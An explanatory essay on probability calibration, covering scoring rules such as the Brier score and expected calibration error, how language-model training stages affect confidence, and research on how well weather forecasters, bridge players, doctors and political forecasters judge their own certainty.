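# How training shapes the confidence of AI systems: lessons from research on expert calibration

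## What calibration is and how language models are trained

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a person or machine assigns to statements match how often those statements turn out to be true. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Psychologists have measured the calibration of weather forecasters, doctors and other experts for decades and have found large differences between them. Researchers now also measure the calibration of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are trained in several stages, and calibration that is good after the first stage often gets worse in the later ones.

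### Calibration, discrimination and assertiveness

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, defines an assessor as calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that are true at each assigned probability equals that probability. Of the statements assigned 80%, for example, 80% should be true. If only 70% are true, the assessor is overconfident, and if 95% are true, the assessor is underconfident. Calibration is a property of many judgments taken together. Someone who assigns 70% to a single claim that proves false has not necessarily made a mistake, but someone who assigns 70% to 10,000 independent claims, of which only 25 prove true, certainly has. Over a whole set of answers, an assessor is overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the share of answers they got right, and underconfident if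 it is lower.

A judge can be well calibrated without being useful. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes a doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being a boy. About half of newborns are boys, so the doctor is well calibrated, but the predictions don't help anyone tell boys from girls. The doctor lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Researchers usually measure a language model's discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so a model can score well even if all its probabilities are far too high.

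Confidence, in this sense, is a probability, while assertiveness is how firmly a model words its claims and whether it answers at all. A model is over-assertive if it answers more often or more firmly than its accuracy warrants, and under-assertive if it hedges, declines or backs down too much. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. GPT-5-mini often declined and made many fewer errors, but it also gave slightly fewer right answers. The models differed in how willing they were to answer, but these results don't show what probabilities they put on their answers, which could even have been identical.

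A model's stated confidence can also be inconsistent with its willingness to answer. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models from the Qwen2.5 family to state their confidence from 0 to 100. In a separate prompt, they let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering gains points on average when the chance of being right is above two thirds, and at 90% the average gain is 0.7 points. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more, so either the stated confidence or the decision to pass was wrong, and possibly both.

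### The Brier score

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, states 90% for each, and gets 70 right. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all cases. Lower is better. Each right answer here costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is

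(70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25.

If the model had stated 70% every time, its score would have been (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21, which is 0.04 lower. That difference is the square of 0.2, the gap between 90% and 70%. The remaining 0.21 equals 0.7 × 0.3 and is the lowest score the model could get by stating the same confidence for every answer.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when forecasters state the probability they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let *q* be the true probability and *p* the stated one:

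Expected score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on *p*, so the score is lowest at *p* = *q* and nowhere else.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and the outcome, its expected value would be *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), a straight line in *p*. A forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would then minimize the expected penalty by stating 100%, so a score that looks reasonable can push an honest forecaster into overconfidence.

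The Brier score also rewards discrimination. Suppose the model can sort the same 100 answers into 50 that it marks 90%, of which 45 are right, and 50 that it marks 50%, of which 25 are right. It still has 70 right answers, but the score falls to 0.17. Lichtenstein and colleagues explain this with a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The score equals the uncertainty in the questions (0.21 here), plus a term for miscalibration, minus a term called resolution, which grows as the groups' shares of right answers move away from the overall share.

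| Confidence stated for the 100 answers | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 50 answers, 50% for the other 50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The middle row is another form of the doctor's forecast. Anyone who knows their average accuracy can be calibrated by stating it every time, without showing which answers are wrong. Climatological forecasts in meteorology, which repeat the historical record for the date, have the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery observe that these forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning they spread probability too widely to be much help.

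### Expected calibration error

Most papers on language models report expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, usually 10 or 15 bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

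ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|.

A model that gives 90% confidence on all 100 questions and gets 70 right uses only one bin, and its ECE is 0.2. The other two rows of the table both have an ECE of zero, although the last row is plainly the better forecast. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE toward zero just by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so a model that is far too cautious could have an ECE of 0.2 as well.

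The result also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 82% confidence and gets 46 right, and gives another 50 with 88% confidence and gets 39 right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, its underconfidence in the first group cancels its overconfidence in the second. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% raises the ECE to 0.10. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) describes this cancellation as the reason that too few bins understate the error. Adding bins does not fully solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer answers and its measured accuracy becomes noisier.

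Language models make the problem worse by using only a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the confidence values OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many subjects, clustered on numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. Its ECE changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. A shift of that size can matter in a close comparison, though it would not make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. When Ghosh and colleagues went from 15 bins to 10, the ECE of one confidence measure fell from 0.050 to 0.034 and that of another from 0.037 to 0.033, so the second measure's clear lead almost vanished. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins, the average confidence and some measure of discrimination.

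### The stages of training

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Training happens in stages, which adjust the model's internal numbers to change these probabilities toward different goals.

In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

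Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers, using the same logarithmic penalty. The model learns the format and manner of an assistant from these examples. But they reflect what their writers knew and don't show which questions this particular model tends to get wrong.

Preference training uses people's choices between answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Both methods favour the kinds of answers people liked, so they reward truth only to the extent that people noticed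 it.

Correctness-reward training, known in papers as RLVR, suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore tracks correctness, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution, and "I don't know" gets the same as a mistake. The model's stated confidence does not affect the reward unless developers add a term for it, as some now do with scoring rules.

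### Why next-word prediction favours calibration

The logarithmic penalty in the first stage is a strictly proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method for fitting probabilities to data. The first stage therefore scores billions of a base model's small forecasts by a rule under which honest probabilities do best.

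*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favoured answer to a certain kind of question but is right 60% of the time. Reducing that 70% to 60% would lower its average penalty, from about 0.696 to 0.673 if there are only two possible answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower the penalty. They then assume that training on next-word prediction leaves few easy improvements unused. This assumption has partial theoretical support but no full proof.

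An improvement is easy only if the model can work out, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. It should be able to do this for the capital of France, but it will probably often be unable to for a long calculation, where it reaches the answer by working through the steps.

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from several families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, including the small ones. Base models that reasoned step by step on school mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the rest. Many of the post-trained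 models were miscalibrated, typically toward overconfidence.

The study also compares three models built on Mistral-7B at different stages of training. The base model and the version with SFT alone were better calibrated than the version with SFT followed by DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since SFT keeps the logarithmic penalty and DPO does not, but the evidence comes from a single line of small models. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training, but it does not predict that preference training must damage it.

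A calibrated base model can still write many false statements. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model may spread its probability sensibly over many dates, and whichever date it then writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The answer may show no sign of the model's uncertainty, because that uncertainty is in the probabilities, which the reader does not see.

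### Three ways of measuring a model's confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. Answer probability is the probability the model's output distribution assigns to the answer. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, as in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues. The evidence suggests that these methods do not all measure the same quantity.

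Answer probability depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer, even though it looks like the most objective measure. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the prompt before it. The mean probability of the answer was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a short guess and a probability. The models were underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In 8 settings, changing the prompt also changed whether answer probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Phrasing is probably part of the reason. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but they compete for probability, and an assistant given a bare question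 may well assign more probability to the full sentence.

Stated confidence is often far higher than both a model's accuracy and the probability it assigns to its answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested assistant models on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. The models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their answer probability. The answer probabilities were also poorly calibrated. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, they had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50, compared with 0.78 for stated confidence.

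Findings conflict on whether agreement does better than stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two on 842 questions, after recalibrating the stated confidence. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, largely because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence did better on 100 trivia questions with two model families, with an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. That study measured agreement more crudely, with three extra samples per question where Ghosh and colleagues drew ten, and it had only 17 wrong answers. Its result still exposes a weakness of agreement. A model that has learned something false will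 repeat it consistently, and for six of the 17 errors, all the extra samples matched the wrong answer.

Researchers have fewer ways to measure confidence in the leading commercial models. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models through their online interfaces and got usable token probabilities from none, so they had to rely on stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, although OpenAI had reported a loss of calibration in GPT-4 in 2023. Much of the detailed evidence on answer probabilities therefore comes from smaller open models.

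### Four explanations of miscalibration

Four explanations of miscalibration apply, in principle, to both experts and language models. The simplest is missing feedback. People who rarely find out whether they were right cannot correct their confidence, so calibration should be worst where outcomes arrive late or never. Another is bad scoring, which feedback alone would not fix. An exam that gives no marks for "I don't know" makes guessing the best policy, so changing the marking should change how people answer.

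Others blame overconfidence on audiences that like confidence. Clients may choose the adviser who sounds sure, and the people who compare answers for preference training may also favor answers that sound sure. If so, confidence should rise with the need to please. The remaining explanation is that a model has a usable signal of its uncertainty but doesn't express it in words. In that case, the probabilities it assigns to its answers, or the agreement among its repeated answers, should separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does.

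## Which professions judge their own certainty well

Weather forecasters have the longest record of good calibration, and expert bridge players did well in a much smaller study. Doctors judging pneumonia and experts forecasting politics did worse. But these groups answered very different questions, and the difficulty of the questions can make the same person look overconfident or underconfident. The comparison therefore needs checking before anyone tries to explain the differences.

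### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has given the public rain probabilities nationwide since 1965. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports that Hartford, Connecticut, had them from 1955, and Los Angeles and San Francisco soon after. A forecast of 30% means a 30% chance of at least 0.01 inches of rain at a given point during a stated period, and a rain gauge soon shows whether that much fell. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) describes the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail.

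One of those sets covers April 1967 to March 1968, with forecasts from sites all over the country. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce curves from it, each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. For the period right after the forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of only 0.03, ignoring the direction of the error. Calibration was a little worse for later periods, but even two periods later the average gap was 0.05.

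Earlier forecasters had not done so well. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities for 1,095 rain forecasts, and these were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, since people mind carrying an unneeded umbrella less than getting soaked. In 4,138 forecasts published in 1962, the probabilities were too low when rain was unlikely and too high when it was likely. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited the later improvement to forecasters' growing experience with probabilities, and to the 1967–68 data coming from their daily work rather than from experiments. But in an experiment in Seattle and Great Falls, Montana, published in 1974, forecasters again overstated the chance of rain, this time over 7,188 judgments.

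The definition of rain also affects how well calibrated forecasters appear. Forecasters in Hartford made 3,174 forecasts for six-hour periods, and it was unclear whether they meant to count a trace of rain, less than 0.01 inches. Their forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted as rain, but too high if traces counted as dry weather.

How well temperature forecasters judge their certainty can depend heavily on the form of the question. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes four experienced forecasters in Denver. Two of them chose temperature ranges to have a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the day's high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside these ranges 45% and 73% of the time, close to what they intended. The other two had to use ranges exactly 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide and state a probability for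 each. Over 122 forecasts, their stated probabilities averaged 60% and 80%, but the temperature fell inside the ranges only 46% and 66% of the time.

The second pair were overconfident, giving probabilities 14 percentage points too high for both ranges, but they don't seem to have been worse at forecasting temperature. Their 5-degree ranges contained the temperature about as often as the first pair's 50% ranges, which averaged 6.2 degrees. Only two people used each method, so the difference could have come from the method or the people. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, still concluded from a wider set of programs that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for temperature as well as rain.

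Murphy and Winkler found a limit to rain forecasters' reliability in an experiment in St. Louis. Fourteen forecasters produced 771 sets of probabilities in the winter of 1972–73. Their forecasts for individual points were reliable, but it rained somewhere in the metropolitan area considerably more often than they forecast. The chance of rain *anywhere* in the area can't be lower than the chance at any one point and will often be higher, yet in 685 of the sets they repeated their highest figure for a single point. They had years of practice with the official point forecast and little or none with the area forecast.

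*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, a later analysis of the national rain forecasts, found them relatively well calibrated and skillful but somewhat lacking in discrimination, the ability to separate wet days from dry ones.

### Bridge players

In bridge, two pairs of players hold an auction, and the winning pair commits to taking a certain number of tricks. One member of that pair, the declarer, then tries to take them. In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), the psychologist Gideon Keren had tournament players state the probability that the declarer would succeed. The experts were well calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

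Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the task with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 predictions. Declarers made about 40% of the contracts that players had called impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those called certain or nearly certain. Wishful thinking does not seem to be the reason, because declarers and their partners gave predictions similar to those of their opponents, who wanted the contract to fail. The Warsaw study had no expert group, so it supports Keren's result only for amateurs.

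Skill may not fully explain the gap between Keren's experts and amateurs. Players decide in the auction which contracts to attempt, so the two groups would have faced different contracts even with the same cards. The experts' contracts may also have been more likely to succeed.

### Physicians

In the best-known medical study, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981), doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the chance that their patients had pneumonia. On a calibration curve, which plots how often something happens against the stated probability, such estimates lie below the diagonal line of perfect calibration. But the doctors were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predicted pneumonia, and they appeared to correctly use the base rate, which is the overall frequency of pneumonia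 among such patients.

These findings are compatible. Suppose three groups of patients have a 2%, 10% and 30% chance of pneumonia, and a doctor estimates 10%, 40% and 70%. The doctor has ranked the groups correctly and would know whom to examine first, but every estimate is far too high.

Overestimating the chance of a disease also differs from overconfidence. Of 100 patients in the middle group, 10 have pneumonia, but the doctor gives each a 40% chance of having it. The doctor's best guess for every patient is therefore "no pneumonia", with 60% confidence. That guess is right 90 times out of 100, so the doctor is underconfident in it. In the group given a 70% chance, the best guess is pneumonia, and the doctor is badly overconfident. *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Griffin, 2012; chapter first printed in 2002) uses a separate term, overprediction, for judgments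 that are all higher than the frequency of the event. That term fits the doctors and the Salt Lake City forecasters better than overconfidence does. Doctors may also have reason to overestimate, because missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than checking for one that isn't there.

### Political experts and tournament forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. According to the online summary *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated three possible outcomes of a political or economic event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. The outcomes might be that a government loses power, keeps it or strengthens its position at the next election, or they might be three bands of future economic growth.

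The experts were persistently overconfident, and people forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), the experts also lacked several things that help: rewards for accuracy, training in using probabilities, practice, and prompt, clear feedback.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues studied confidence in a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. They were overconfident by about 3%, mostly because of their most confident forecasts. As news came in, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

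The researchers also tested the effects of training and teamwork experimentally. Some forecasters received about an hour of training, in which they learned to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. The training roughly halved their overconfidence over the following year. Some worked in teams, sharing forecasts and comments through a website without having to meet. Training and teamwork together reduced overconfidence to 1%.

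This is a remarkable result for such uncertain subjects, but it does not show that political experts in general could do as well. The forecasters were volunteers, recruited partly through professional societies and science blogs, who completed roughly two hours of tests and exercises before starting. The researchers also chose the questions, payments and response formats with good calibration in mind. Tetlock's experts had answered different questions, on a different scale, in a different period.

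### How difficulty creates apparent overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it can appear even in someone whose confidence is exactly right overall.

Suppose a judge answers 60 questions, getting 90% of the 30 easy ones right and 60% of the 30 hard ones. The judge can't always tell which kind a question is. Of the easy questions, 20 feel easy and 10 feel hard. Of the hard ones, 10 feel easy and 20 feel hard.

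Thirty questions feel easy, then, and the judge gets 24 of them right (18 of the 20 easy ones and 6 of the 10 hard ones). Thirty feel hard, and the judge gets 21 right (9 of 10 and 12 of 20). From experience, the judge states 80% when a question feels easy and 70% when it feels hard. Both figures are correct. But a researcher who sorts the questions by their real difficulty gets this:

| Questions | Average confidence | Share right | Apparent error |
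|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 77% | 90% | underconfident by 13 points |
| 30 hard | 73% | 60% | overconfident by 13 points |
| All 60 | 75% | 75% | none |

If the researcher had used only the hard questions, the judge would have looked overconfident, even with the same reasoning. A judge can adjust their confidence only to the signs of difficulty they notice, so their confidence varies less than their accuracy does.

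In a 1962 experiment reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked experienced clinical psychologists, trainees and undergraduates to judge from 200 personality test profiles whether each patient had entered hospital for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall. But on the easiest profiles, which a statistical formula classified with 92% accuracy, they were all underconfident, with 83% confidence and 87% accuracy. If Oskamp had used only those profiles, he would have concluded that clinical psychologists were underconfident.

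The Warsaw bridge study seems to test the effect, because Krawczyk and Wilamowski used overtricks, the tricks a declarer takes beyond the contract, as a sign that a contract was easy. Players were much less prone to overestimate success on contracts with more overtricks. Part of this link is automatic, because a declarer can take overtricks only on a contract that succeeds, and no prediction can be too high for a contract that succeeds.

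### Base rates

Professions also differ in how common the events they forecast are. Koehler and colleagues considered this kind of difference when they examined how well research on heuristics and biases, which traces errors of judgment to mental shortcuts, explains the patterns in experts' judgments. The philosopher Kevin Dorst summarizes their account in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020), writing that people rely too much on the strength of the evidence and disregard its weight. For example, a doctor would focus on how much a patient looks like a pneumonia case and give too little thought to how reliable that impression is. The same psychologists developed this idea, which they call case-based judgment, in *Modeling patterns of probability calibration with random support theory* (2005).

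Ignoring how common a disease is would have a similar effect. Suppose a set of symptoms is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. A doctor who ignores the base rate starts from a 50% chance of disease and so arrives at 80%. If half of the clinic's patients have the disease, 80% is correct and the doctor is well calibrated. In a clinic where only 10% have it, the true probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%, so the same estimate is far too high. Where 90% have it, the true probability is about 97%, so the estimate is too low.

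On this account, the error is real but depends on how well the habit of neglecting base rates suits the setting, so a profession could look well calibrated merely because the events it predicts are neither very rare nor very common. Neglect of base rates probably does not explain why the pneumonia doctors overestimated the probability of the disease, because they appeared to use base rates correctly.

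### From miscalibration to irrationality

Dorst's more radical objection is that calibration studies measure how confident people are and how often they are right, but not how confident they *should* be, given their evidence. Psychologists conclude from these studies that people are more confident than they should be. That follows only if a rational person would have been calibrated on the same test, and Dorst argues that a rational person often would not have been.

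One of his examples is an urn with 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones. Someone is about to draw a single coin and toss it 100 times. The rational confidence that any given toss will land heads is 60%. Yet the coin will land heads either every time or never, so a rational person is certain to be badly miscalibrated. Because every toss has the same result, 100 tosses provide no more information than one.

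The choice of questions can have the same effect. Dorst gave a few dozen people a short quiz with two possible answers per question. Their average confidence was 64%, but they got only 44% right. That is worse than chance, which suggests that the questions were misleading. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned about such questions, giving the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Someone who follows sensible clues to the wrong answer will look overconfident without having reasoned badly.

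Dorst thinks miscalibration is evidence of irrationality in simple conditions, where the questions are random and unrelated. But he argues that real studies usually don't meet those conditions, and that we should expect rational people to show both the hard-easy effect and a similar effect of base rates. Researchers should therefore work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be on a given test, and compare people with that standard instead of with perfect calibration.

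A result in Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) helps to show where the objection applies. A person whose probabilities are consistent should always expect to be calibrated if they learn the outcome of each event before judging the next. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. In Dorst's example, anyone who sees the first toss knows how the other 99 will land and can give each the right probability. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspected that the many earlier findings of overconfidence were valid.

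### Which comparisons survive

For someone who has to use a judge's probabilities, their accuracy matters more than whether the judge is rational. If doctors put the chance of an illness at 70% when it is really 30%, patients will get treatment they don't need, even if the doctors reasoned well from misleading signs. The measured gaps between confidence and accuracy remain even if Dorst is right to question whether bias causes them. The hard-easy effect is a bigger problem for ranking professions, because a gap of 10 points in one field and 5 in another may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the judgment of the people answering them.

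The weather record is good evidence about calibration because it comes from daily work rather than questions a researcher picked, and forecasters soon learn what happened. Under those conditions, even Dorst's rational judge should be calibrated, so calibration is a fair test of their judgment. Rain forecasters are well calibrated, at least for the kind of forecast they make every day.

Selecting hard questions can't explain the bridge amateurs' false certainty either. If a judge is always right when claiming certainty, that will hold for any subset of questions, however hard. The near-certain predictions in Warsaw may include some made with only 90% confidence, but about a quarter of those contracts failed, which is too many even for 90% confidence. The evidence for a difference between Keren's experts and amateurs is weaker, since the experts may have been playing contracts that were more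 likely to succeed.

Dorst's objection is strongest for political forecasts. Tetlock's experts often waited a long time for an answer, and a single upheaval can decide many forecasts at once, like the coin from the urn. Their forecasts were too confident, but it is hard to tell how much of that came from poor reasoning and how much from bad luck or bad evidence. The gap between them and the tournament forecasters doesn't measure the value of better conditions either, because the two groups answered different questions. The comparison within the tournament is much stronger evidence. Trained and untrained forecasters took part in the same competition, so harder questions can't easily explain why an hour of training removed about half of the overconfidence.

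## The view that feedback on repeated problems produces calibration

The simplest explanation of the weather forecasters' record is that they answer nearly the same question every day and soon find out whether it rained. On this view, people become well calibrated when similar problems keep coming up and the outcomes are prompt and clear. In experiments, feedback usually reduces overconfidence, although people seem to learn little more than to lower all their confidence estimates. Some language models receive enormous amounts of feedback and remain overconfident, which is harder to explain on this view.

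### Why repetition should help

The psychologist Gideon Keren, who found that expert bridge players were well calibrated, distinguished related items from unrelated ones. Bridge players answer the same question about every contract, so they can apply the lessons of one hand to the next. In a typical laboratory quiz, people might answer a question about whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome and then one about zoology, so a mistake on the first teaches them little about the second.

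Repetition also matters because miscalibration is hard to detect from a few forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is right only 60% of the time when she says 70%. Over 20 such forecasts, she would get about 12 right instead of 14, a shortfall that could easily be bad luck. Over 100, she would get about 60 right instead of 70, and a shortfall of 10 is about twice the usual chance variation. A weather forecaster can collect 100 similar cases in a few months, while someone who predicts the fall of governments may never collect that many.

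*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the best-known account of what skilled intuition requires. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were good. They agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment with valid cues, meaning stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet these conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

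Kahneman and Klein found support in a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and accountants did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some tasks. Predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback were among the features that separated the successful fields from the rest.

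These lists are about accuracy, though, and calibration requires less. After enough prompt feedback, a stockbroker with no ability to pick shares could become perfectly calibrated by giving each pick the same chance of success as a random one. So feedback alone should be enough for calibration, although valid cues should still matter for discrimination.

Kahneman's early career suggests otherwise. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He remained just as confident about each new candidate, and later called this the illusion of validity. The feedback was clear and was about a task he did repeatedly, but it described the assessments as a group, while he was judging one person at a time.

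### Finding out the answers

The most direct test is to tell people the right answer after each judgment and see whether their calibration improves. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) reviews earlier experiments of this kind, whose results largely followed Keren's distinction. In one, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Their overconfidence disappeared by the fourth round if they received feedback but otherwise lasted throughout. When the quiz questions were unrelated, feedback generally had no effect on confidence. The one exception was a small experiment with ten people per group, where feedback helped those working on a computer but not those using paper.

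Related items seem to make it possible for people to learn calibration from feedback, but they don't guarantee it. People were underconfident when judging which of two weights was heavier or which side of a figure had a gap, and feedback had no effect, even though both tasks are very repetitive. When people compared the sizes of European capitals or countries, feedback reduced their underconfidence on easy pairs but not their overconfidence on hard pairs.

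Niu and Harvey's own experiments used related items. For each of 20 unnamed countries, participants saw ten years of inflation figures, forecast the next year's figure, and stated the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. One group learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts but got no feedback on the last ten. The other group got no feedback at all.

The results from 87 people modestly favour feedback. Over the last ten countries, the group that had received feedback was overconfident by 24 percentage points, and the other group by 38. Because the advantage outlasted the feedback, Niu and Harvey conclude that people had learned something rather than just tried harder while someone was checking. But the feedback group had also been overconfident by 24 points in the first half. The gap appeared because the other group grew more confident with practice,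 apparently assuming they were improving. The feedback group's Brier score in the second half was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

A larger experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, gave some people feedback after every forecast, some after every second forecast, and some only twice in ten forecasts. Feedback reduced overconfidence by about 5 points on average, and getting more of it made no clear difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that calibration builds up slowly over years of practice. People may have needed only one or two reminders that their forecasts missed more often than they thought.

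### Seeing one's own record

Performance feedback summarizes how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, showing, for example, that they were right only 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. It has a better record than feedback on individual answers. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, participants saw a graph of their calibration and several scores, and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first session's feedback. A three-session version gave the same pattern.

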